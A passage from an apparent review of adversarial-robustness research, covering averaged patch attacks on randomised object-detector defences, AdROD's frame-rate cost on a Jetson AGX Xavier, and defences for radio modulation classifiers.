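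Wu and colleagues also tested their defence against an averaged attack, a test that is missing for HyperAdv. Their attacker knew everything except the random noise and averaged over generated detectors while designing the patch. The attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%, which suggests that this kind of defence can withstand averaging. But an attack averaged over ten detectors did worse than one averaged over two, even against the undefended detector. More information should not weaken an attacker, so the optimisation may have failed, and a method like ARC might do better. The attacker was also limited to changing the part of the image covered by the patch, whereas a radio attacker can change every sample.

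AdROD shows how much such a defence slows small hardware. Running ten detectors on every frame took 13 times as long as running one and reduced the frame rate on a Jetson AGX Xavier from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. A second mode runs the ordinary detector until an object it has been tracking suddenly disappears, and only then generates others. This took 1.03 times as long as the undefended detector when there was no attack and about five times as long during one. A spectrum monitor could similarly generate extra classifiers only when the label of a continuing transmission suddenly changes. But a sender that perturbed its signal from the first window would never trigger the check, because the monitor would have no earlier label for comparison.

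Most defences for modulation classifiers take other approaches, such as the meta-learning of Owfi and colleagues and the denoiser of Liu and colleagues. Both papers, from 2025 and 2026, still describe adversarial training as either the most widely used defence or a well-validated one, although in 2024 Zhang and colleagues had judged it unsuitable for reliable radio systems.
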